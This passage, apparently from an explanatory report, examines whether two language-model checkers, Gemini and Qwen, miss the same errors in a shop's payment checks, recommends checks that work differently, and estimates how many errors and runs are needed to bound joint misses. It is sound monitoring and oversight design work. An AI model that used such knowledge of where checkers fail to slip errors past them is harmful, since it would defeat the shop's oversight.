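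Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, although about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. This is weak evidence that their failures are unrelated. Gemini failed on only one substance and Qwen on only three others. With just seven substances in that part of the test, chance alone would produce no overlap more than half the time.

The shop can reduce shared failures by using checks that work in different ways. A program that compares each payment with the order ledger does not depend on how a language model reads the customer's message, although it will repeat any mistake in the ledger. To measure how often two checkers miss the same error, the shop needs a sample of real errors rather than ordinary runs. To show with 95% confidence that they both miss less than 1% of errors, it needs 299 independent errors, each caught by at least one checker. At three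 serious failures per 1,000 runs, collecting that many would take about 100,000 runs. The shop could plant known errors instead, but the result would apply to real errors only if the planted ones were equally hard to spot.
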